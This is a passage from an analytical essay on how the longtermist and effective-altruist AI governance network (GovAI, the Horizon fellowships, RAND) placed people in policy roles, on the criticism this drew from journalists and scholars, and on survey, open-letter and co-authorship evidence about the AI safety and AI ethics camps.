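Markus Anderljung took on public roles without leaving GovAI. He had been a consultant at EY in Sweden before he became GovAI's deputy director. GovAI then seconded him to the Cabinet Office as an AI policy specialist, and he returned to a senior post. In 2024 he became a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He worked on the part that explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act for models with systemic risk. By early 2026 that work had ended and he was GovAI's director of policy and research. He was also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and a member of an OECD expert group.

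Anderljung helped to draft European rules while GovAI remained his main employer, so a dataset that recorded only main employers would miss that work. It could also miss the secondments of other GovAI staff to the OECD, the AI Security Institute and the British department responsible for technology. Secondments make it harder to separate a research group from the officials it advises. Through Anderljung's work on the code, GovAI had a part in drafting the rules while it was also advising frontier AI companies likely to fall under them.

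### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, places its fellows directly in policy jobs, whereas GovAI's fellows do research first and look for a policy job afterwards. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot traces the idea to 2019, when he was helping to hire staff for CSET. He met people who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere to gain policy experience, but very few programmes offered it.

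Zwetsloot had a doctorate in political science and had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI, but he had never run a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy, which he knew as CSET's main funder, incubated the Horizon fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class, in 2022. Horizon then became a separate organisation.

The fellowship starts with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how American policymaking works and how to write for officials. Fellows then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host agree that they are a good match, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress, or the reverse. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that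 he attracted people who would refuse a government salary later.

According to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, more than 80 Horizon fellows had taken up posts by early 2026, including some in the White House, and the institute was preparing another 35. Those are large numbers for such specialised work. A congressional office with no AI expert of its own may rely heavily on a fellow it gets for free.

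Horizon has responded to worries about influence by saying that neither it nor its donors tell fellows what to think. Zwetsloot said Horizon takes no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that it refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. According to the directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon also says it accepts no corporate or government funding. Journalists have still questioned its links to Open Philanthropy.

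The fellows' work offers some support for Zwetsloot's account, since any funder who wanted every fellow to work on superintelligence did not get that result. He mentioned projects on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow helped run the federal programme that distributed free COVID tests and masks.

But these rules apply only after Horizon has selected its fellows, and the selection matters too. Most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, which were also the main concerns of *Future Proof*. Longtermists would choose those two subjects, but so might any congressional committee that lacked scientists. To tell whether Horizon favours applicants who worry about catastrophe, one would need to know what successful and unsuccessful applicants believed when they applied.

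Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, but says it was too early to judge the effect on their careers confidently. Horizon selects people who want to stay in public service, so if its selection works, we should expect most fellows to stay even if the placements change nobody's plans.

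### Destinations across the political spectrum

GovAI's alumni have held roles at an unusually wide range of institutions. Its website lists the US Senate, the Department of Commerce and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The think tanks it lists include the Tony Blair Institute, the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group.

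The list of alumni roles has no numbers or dates. The Heritage Foundation could be on it because one person spent a few months there, and some alumni may have held their listed roles before they came to GovAI. The evidence for the Foundation for American Innovation is better. GovAI names it as a destination for fellows from 2025, and that year the foundation published a piece by GovAI's Sam Manning on how the Department of Labor could study AI's effects on jobs.

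GovAI has tried to reach both American parties. It describes its Washington fellowship as "bipartisan", along with a free evening course for people who already work in American government and think tanks. GovAI's alumni have spread well beyond organisations funded by effective altruists, which is evidence that they have entered the mainstream, at least in the jobs they hold.

Career records are much better evidence of where people work than of what they believe. A former fellow at the Department of War might have longtermist reasons for being there that no career record would show. People can also change their minds without changing jobs. If a researcher lost faith in longtermism in 2022 but stayed at GovAI to study labour markets, a career dataset would show no change.

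People also move into the research groups from outside. IAPS's 2024 fellows included Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer who went on to GovAI, and Rida Fayyaz, who had managed technical projects at companies such as Tesla and Apple and went on to Microsoft. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Calvin Duff, who spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and reported on national security trials in Hong Kong. He then took a GovAI fellowship, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He later joined IAPS as a senior fellow.

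## What journalists and critical scholars found

Journalists began to treat these careers as a political story in the autumn of 2023, when Politico published three articles about them. On 14 September, Laurie Clarke published "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Brendan Bordelon wrote about AI fellows in Washington on 13 October, and about RAND and President Biden's executive order on AI in mid-December. The reporters mostly traced money and jobs, while critical scholars studied the same network's ideas and working habits.

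### Westminster before the Bletchley summit

Clarke's article appeared about seven weeks before the AI summit at Bletchley Park. People from the longtermist network had access to the British government by then. CLTR had been pressing ministers about extreme risks since at least 2021, and GovAI had lent Anderljung to the Cabinet Office. The summit's programme also fits the headline. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The government said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with harms such as bias and misinformation.

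It is much less clear that the network caused this focus. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A prime minister with no longtermist advisers could have picked up the worry from a newspaper. Some commentators were sure the network was responsible. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that billionaires' money had bought them respectability.

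### The fellows in Washington

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the October article's more specific findings. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

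The placements were legal because a 1970 act allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in Congress or the federal government. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and Horizon has a web page introducing its fellows, so Lazzaro exaggerates in calling the influence covert.

Politico also claimed that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and that critics feared this would divert Congress from more immediate rules. The ties are real, but the diversion is an inference. A reporter would need to find a bill or briefing that changed because of a fellow's involvement, and Lazzaro's summary includes no such example.

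Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American's *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, he said Horizon had begun the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, until it could create its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing them.

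The computer scientist Deborah Raji made a different objection. She argued that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license AI developers, and that this would entrench the few companies able to cope with a licensing regime. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. They could both be right, because a rule that applies only above some level of capability doesn't burden a small company today but becomes an obstacle if the company grows enough to compete with the leaders.

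Raji's suspicion also had a factual basis in Open Philanthropy's personal ties to the industry. VentureBeat pointed out that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and that he used to sit on OpenAI's board. These ties are a reason for the foundation to handle conflicts of interest carefully, but they don't show that any fellow favoured either company.

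### RAND and the executive order

The December article came closest to showing an effect on policy. Senator Ted Cruz restated its findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. They worked mainly on section 4 of the order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Cruz added that all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 were in the order that Biden signed on 30 October.

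RAND described its role more modestly. A spokesperson said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Another statement, which DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes, described researching important topics and sharing that research as RAND's ordinary work. According to Liberty Nation, an AI researcher who spoke to Politico thought that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it supplied key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. By that standard, most think tanks are influence operations, since they exist partly to suggest policies that governments have not thought of.

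Politico also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and it described Matheny and Alstott as well-known effective altruists. The money may well have paid for people with the time to write drafts. But Matheny and Alstott had worked together in Biden's White House before they joined RAND, so officials had a reason to ask for their help regardless of who funded RAND. There is good evidence that RAND helped write the order, but no evidence that Open Philanthropy chose its contents.

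Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre that received Open Philanthropy funding, told VentureBeat that Politico had used a "conspiratorial tone" to describe what RAND had done for decades. VentureBeat had asked him about his report on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. He said that the order's provisions on weights came from commitments companies had made to the White House months before his report, and that his centre had not been directly involved. He thought its work might have indirectly influenced other parts of the order.

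### The criticism moves to the right

The critics Politico quoted in October were mostly worried about bias and corporate power. The next day The New American, a conservative magazine, retold the story as one about companies that stoke fear for profit, and others on the right soon took it up. An anonymous biosecurity researcher had told Politico's Bordelon that funders linked to effective altruism were "an epic infiltration" of policy circles, a phrase repeated in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*. In April 2024, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* attacked the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to a federal standards agency as part of an "infiltration" by effective altruist ideologues.

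Cruz's letter of September 2024 combined the two criticisms. He argued, as Raji had, that the government's plans would protect powerful AI companies, and he also treated the executive order as a new way to censor conservatives. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also placed Matheny on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat reported that Matheny's term had ended nine months earlier. Among other things, Cruz asked RAND to identify everyone who had worked on the order and everyone at RAND who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021.

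In 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, examined Horizon more closely. Its article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, drew on Horizon's funding, its staff's earlier jobs and its own profiles of its fellows. Two of the profiles mention export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

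The article then connects Horizon to the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had a Horizon fellow in his office, introduced the bill. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The timing is suggestive, but the Examiner notes that national-security hawks also want export controls, so Banks could have introduced the bill without advice from Horizon.

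Horizon repeated to the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, and said that its fellows span the ideological spectrum. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and that some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

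By November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, had taken up the attack. He accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global campaign to frighten people about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its potential.

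A gap between two countries does not establish its cause. Sacks would need to show that American opinion worsened after the foundation's money arrived, or that people are more hopeful in otherwise similar countries where it spent little. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he had long argued for leaving the industry unregulated and his firm invests in technology.

Two months earlier, AlgorithmWatch, a European group, had linked the same ideas to Sacks's own side. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argued that longtermism and effective altruism get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies, especially the current American administration.

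### Critics inside and outside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, who both worked in the field, published one of the earliest scholarly critiques, *Democratising Risk*, at the end of 2021. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combined transhumanism (the hope of improving human beings through technology), the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and strong longtermism. If failing to reach a technologically advanced future counts as an existential catastrophe, they argued, the definition of the risk already contains a contested view of what the future should be like. They also objected that the people who hold this view are few and unrepresentative, yet recommend policies that would affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of ideal futures,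 and the public to have more say in decisions about risk.

A longtermist could reply that future people have no vote, so a more democratic process might neglect them further. A simpler reply is that most policy work doesn't need the utopian part, as in Shulman and Thornley's later cost-benefit case. But a longtermist who gives that reply accepts much of what Cremer and Kemp were asking for.

Cremer and Kemp also reported that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that people had disagreed about whether to publish it because funders might turn against them and their institutions. This is only their account, but it is direct testimony about pressure that does not appear in grant records. They are also an example of people whose jobs tied them closely to the camp's institutions but who rejected many of its ideas.

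Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people in the field build and maintain what sociologists call an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They analysed four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, chooses a career with the help of online forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers from the same forums in the evening.

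They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have become one community, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. The claim that these groups have become one community is convincing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and so lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

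The second half needs evidence from the places people moved to. Forums and prize competitions attract committed members, so a study of them will miss someone who stopped reading the forum in 2021 and now works at a trade ministry. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. AI ethics researchers have their own conferences, funders and favourite texts, and we cannot tell whether the safety community is unusually closed without comparing the two.

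The community's boundary also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would bring in most of the ethics camp. They find the definition appealing but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. This tension suggests that Ahmed and colleagues were describing a real social group rather than inventing one.

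In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed makes the stronger claim that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of that urgency comes from American hostility to China. IAPS's work on chip smuggling gives this claim some support, but Ding's report for FHI and the Safe AI Forum's international dialogues are evidence against it.

### The TESCREAL bundle

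Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most sweeping argument in a 2024 paper. They coined "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and treated the seven as a bundle. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, sets out the central claim that the Anglo-American eugenics movement is the source of the values behind much of companies' race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks.

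The argument depends on two premises: that these movements have a common history, and that this history explains what their members do now. The first has some basis at FHI, where several people were transhumanists and the first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. The second is much weaker, because FHI's work included the race model and Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. Gebru and Torres could answer that people who warned about superintelligence also made it sound worth building, and that Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI. That would be a good argument about unintended effects, but it wouldn't show that the people who gave the warnings wanted the same thing as those racing to build superintelligence.

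In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative about the people it covers. Globaia concedes in its summary of the paper that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies believes all of them, and that many people in AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Given this, the label can describe an intellectual history, but we can't infer from it what a particular researcher thinks. Spiked nevertheless applied it to the people advising the British government.

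### Shared origins and shared agendas

Many of these critics infer people's aims from their backgrounds. After Politico's December article, VentureBeat's reporter searched the Effective Altruism Forum and found that all five people who wrote RAND's report on model weights had strong connections to effective altruism. Nevo replied that effective altruists were until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them.

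To illustrate his reply with numbers, suppose that 70% of experienced specialists have some link to effective altruism, and that the figure is the same for supporters and opponents of a policy. Knowing that a specialist has such a link then doesn't help us predict her view of the policy. The link would be evidence of support only if supporters had it more often than opponents, and we can't establish that from a list of connected supporters because it leaves out the opponents.

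The Examiner treated support for export controls as a sign of the movement's influence. Yet Leung, Fischer and Dafoe were wary of such controls in 2019, while by 2025 IAPS was helping to make them harder to evade. The two positions are compatible, but nobody could have predicted both from a shared origin.

Nevo's reply doesn't remove the worry that a government seeking advice on AI will hear from a narrow range of people if most of the available experts came through one movement. Even without coordination, those experts may disagree about export controls and still share assumptions about which problems deserve attention. That is a reason for governments to look for advisers elsewhere, even if there was no infiltration.

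### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

The other common inference is that attention to extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay by the philosopher and CSER co-founder Huw Price, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later took a milder position. It judged fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

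*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs popular objections that academics had paid little attention to, including the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. That argument works only if attention to AI is limited, talk of extinction takes it from present harms rather than from some unrelated subject, and policymakers would make good use of the attention if they got it back.

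Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about immediate harms. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

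This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, but reading a headline in a survey is very different from setting a legislature's agenda. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It contrasts the experiments with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

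The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Biden's order, which RAND helped to write, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year.

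Attention to present harms can grow and still be crowded out, however. Suppose a legislature holds 100 hearings on AI, 80 of them about present harms. After ChatGPT, it holds 200, and 100 are about present harms. Hearings on present harms have risen by a quarter, but there would have been 160 if their share had stayed the same. Because interest in AI grew enormously in 2023, comparing totals from before and after can't show whether crowding out happened.

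Crowding out is most likely where the number of places is fixed. A foundation can make more grants and a president can sign a longer executive order, but the Bletchley summit had only four roundtables on risk. A senator with room for one AI adviser faces the same constraint, so the fellows' interests matter even if nobody tells them what to think.

### Labels that outsiders apply

These critics called researchers effective altruists, doomers or TESCREALists whether or not the researchers accepted the label, usually on the basis of a grant or a former employer. VentureBeat also found an online profile in which Nevo wrote that he was excited about "almost anything EA-related". Unlike his centre's funding, the profile is evidence that he identified with effective altruism, though it may have been out of date.

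Labels applied by other people can have consequences even if they are wrong. A fellow whose funding is reported in a newspaper may find it harder to get a job with a sceptical senator, whatever she believes about future generations. The publicity also makes it harder to interpret how researchers later describe themselves. Before October 2023, a policy researcher who stopped mentioning effective altruism might simply have lost interest in it. Afterwards, she also had a professional reason not to mention it, and researchers who had never had much to do with the movement had a new reason to say so.

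## Surveys, signatures and co-authorship

Researchers face less pressure from publicity in an anonymous survey, since they can answer without a journalist or future employer finding out. But there appears to be no published survey of whether AI governance researchers regard themselves as part of the safety camp, or as effective altruists. The nearest are three surveys from 2022 and 2023, on the goals researchers favour, the practices they want from AI companies, and how their field should relate to effective altruism.

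### What the surveys asked

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes a survey that Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022. Rethink Priorities sent it to 229 people it had reason to think knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. A comparable goal in global health would be developing a better or cheaper malaria vaccine. Respondents also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, predicted when transformative AI would arrive, and described their overall plan for getting humanity through it safely.

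The announcement contains none of the results. At first, readers had to request access to the folder holding them. In July 2023 the folder became open to anyone with the link, though Rethink Priorities kept its rules on sharing the contents.

Rethink Priorities chose its survey respondents for their knowledge of the longtermist part of AI governance, so their average risk estimate can't show how many people in the whole field are longtermists. Respondents could also know about longtermist governance without agreeing with it. Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, so any respondent who relied on its grants was in effect advising their own funder on where to spend money.

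People may also hold back their real estimates in a survey run by their own community. In a forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a commenter recalled feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities in a 2020 survey by an FHI research scholar. The commenter had also noticed that they gave unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. This is only one person's recollection, but the bias would be hard to detect from the answers alone.

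GovAI's survey on company practices, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), went to 92 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them (55%) replied. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs should" do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a statement and 5% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices, including assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models. Company staff gave an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. The lowest-rated statement, with an average of 0.4, was that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful systems.

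Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. Third-party audits are easy to support when nobody has said who the auditors are or what happens if a model fails. They also say their list of experts leaned strongly towards specialists in AGI safety and governance and was probably biased towards people they knew.

Respondents were asked for no personal details except gender and sector, so the survey can't show which camp the supporters of a practice belong to. Readers can't infer this from the practices either, since people in both camps can favour outside audits.

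Justen, Base and Li, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported on a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum 2023, a meeting for people who help run the effective altruism movement. The organisers invited 54 AI safety experts to take the survey, from organisations that included GovAI, Rethink Priorities and several AI companies, and 19 (35%) replied. Eleven of the 19 worked on governance, and three of those eleven also did technical work.

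A majority of respondents agreed that most organisations with an effective altruist brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Governance respondents agreed much more strongly than technical ones that the field should include many more people who are not effective altruists. Yet a majority of all respondents thought engaging with the movement generally improved people's AI safety work. Respondents mentioned better reasoning and sensible priorities as benefits, and an association with "cultiness" as a drawback.

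A researcher can therefore think well of effective altruism and still not want to work under its name. Some respondents cited the British summit as a reason to act quickly, so people in the field were already considering the merits of the label by the autumn of 2023.

But these answers are about what organisations should do, and respondents did not have to say whether they considered themselves effective altruists. Justen and colleagues also advise reading the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre know well, and anyone who had drifted away from the movement was less likely to be among those experts. A better survey would start from everyone who worked at FHI, GovAI and CLTR in, say, 2021, including those who have since left the field, and ask how they saw themselves then and how they see themselves now. Their memories would be imperfect, but the sample would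 include the people whose identification with the movement is most likely to have changed.

### Four open letters

A signature has the advantage that the researcher chose to make it public, but the main open letters on AI risk made very different demands.

In March 2023, signatories of a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023, signatories of a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

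A researcher could easily accept one of these and reject another. GovAI ran its survey about a month after the pause letter. Respondents mostly agreed that a company should pause development if it detected dangerous capabilities (an average of 1.6), but support was much weaker for a rule against deploying models far more capable than any existing one (0.6). Someone with both opinions might sign the statement on extinction but not the pause letter, and still be as worried as someone who signed both.

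There appears to be no published count of how many signatories of these three letters came from GovAI, IAPS or CLTR. Searching the lists for the organisations' names would not be enough to produce one. IAPS did not exist when the two 2023 letters came out, so its future staff would appear under Rethink Priorities or another employer, and Dafoe would appear under DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute says it checks published signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. These checks help to show that a signature is genuine, but they do not show where the signatory used to work.

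The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was for employees of AI companies, so it can include people from the longtermist research groups only if they had moved to such a company. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

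A copy of the list from 28 July, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,200. The list gives only current employers, so the only way to find former governance researchers is to recognise their names. The Luca Righetti who signed as an OpenAI employee is probably the researcher who studied AI and bioterrorism at GovAI in 2025. A Tanya Singh at Anthropic shares a name with a member of FHI's original governance group, but the name is common and this may be a coincidence. Dafoe is not among the 867 named signatories. He could have signed anonymously or later, or disagreed with the letter.

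Even a confirmed match would be weak evidence of belonging to the safety camp. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, and about three-quarters of the signatories on the July list worked for one of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of either company could therefore sign knowing that their employer approved.

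Signatories also gave a wide range of reasons for signing in the letter's 70 public comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed risks to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment as well as safety. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that governments would invent a bad mechanism in a crisis and concentrate power in a few hands. Klaudia Krawiecka of Meta wrote about what we owe to future generations, but most of the reasons would make sense to someone who cared only about people alive today.

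A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because an employer may have discouraged the person from signing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns publicly. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported. They were objecting to limits on criticising their own companies, which is riskier than signing a letter the company has endorsed.

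British civil servants have to stay politically impartial, which makes it hard for officials such as Leung to sign a public demand to governments. The same applies to a researcher on secondment to a ministry.

GovAI, IAPS and CLTR do not appear to publish any rule on whether staff may sign open letters. *New Survey*, a blog post by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, carries GovAI's standard notice that its research posts give the authors' views and not the organisation's. This suggests that GovAI's staff have some freedom to express their own opinions. But a think tank that wants good relations with both parties has an obvious reason to keep its name off a controversial letter, and a junior researcher might recognise this without a written rule. She might also decline to sign simply because she thinks the letter is badly worded.

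### Who writes papers together

Co-authorship doesn't depend on what people are willing to say publicly about their beliefs. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used it to measure the distance between the safety and ethics camps. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

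Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on their papers. To study the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50%. This is good evidence that the camps are separate, but it seems to miss many of the people in between.

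The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. For every 100 pairs of safety researchers, these rates imply about 77 pairs of ethics researchers and 36 pairs with one researcher from each camp. Same-camp pairs are then 177 out of 213, or 83.1%. These pairs include no third category, so the calculation seems either to have left out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, or to have assigned them to a camp.

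The results for longer chains of co-authors are also less stark than the headline result. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

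Roytburg and Miller argue that contact between the safety and ethics camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. With the camp labels shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%. Most of the dependence therefore arises because a few authors have very many collaborators, as in many academic fields, and only a little of it comes from the divide between safety and ethics.

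Governance researchers are hard to classify under this scheme. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are ethics keywords, while "existential risk" and "AI arms race" are safety keywords. A paper on regulation by someone at GovAI could count as pure ethics, but adding a paragraph on existential risk could make it mixed. Its author would then appear to connect the two camps even if she had never worked with anyone from the ethics camp. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and journals. Think tanks such as IAPS and CLTR mostly write reports, few of which appear in a collection of conference papers. The study gives no separate results for governance papers, so it can't show whether they bring the two camps together.

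Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers almost the opposite way in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). Their 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from a list of individuals and organisations that includes GovAI, FHI and RAND. Under their method, a GovAI paper on regulation would normally count as safety because of where its author works.

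They compared the papers' topics, not their authors' collaborations, and found that the two collections shared concerns, including weak governance. Papers in both treat a lack of international coordination as a risk. But the ethics papers mostly discuss governance as a way to hold someone liable for harm, while the safety papers often focus more on keeping systems reliable and preventing misuse.

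Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the titles and abstracts of the two collections had become more alike over time, with safety papers moving towards the ethics papers rather than the reverse. This is consistent with safety researchers having joined the mainstream, but it could also be partly an effect of AI writing tools, which may be making all academic prose more similar.

### Where the measures agree

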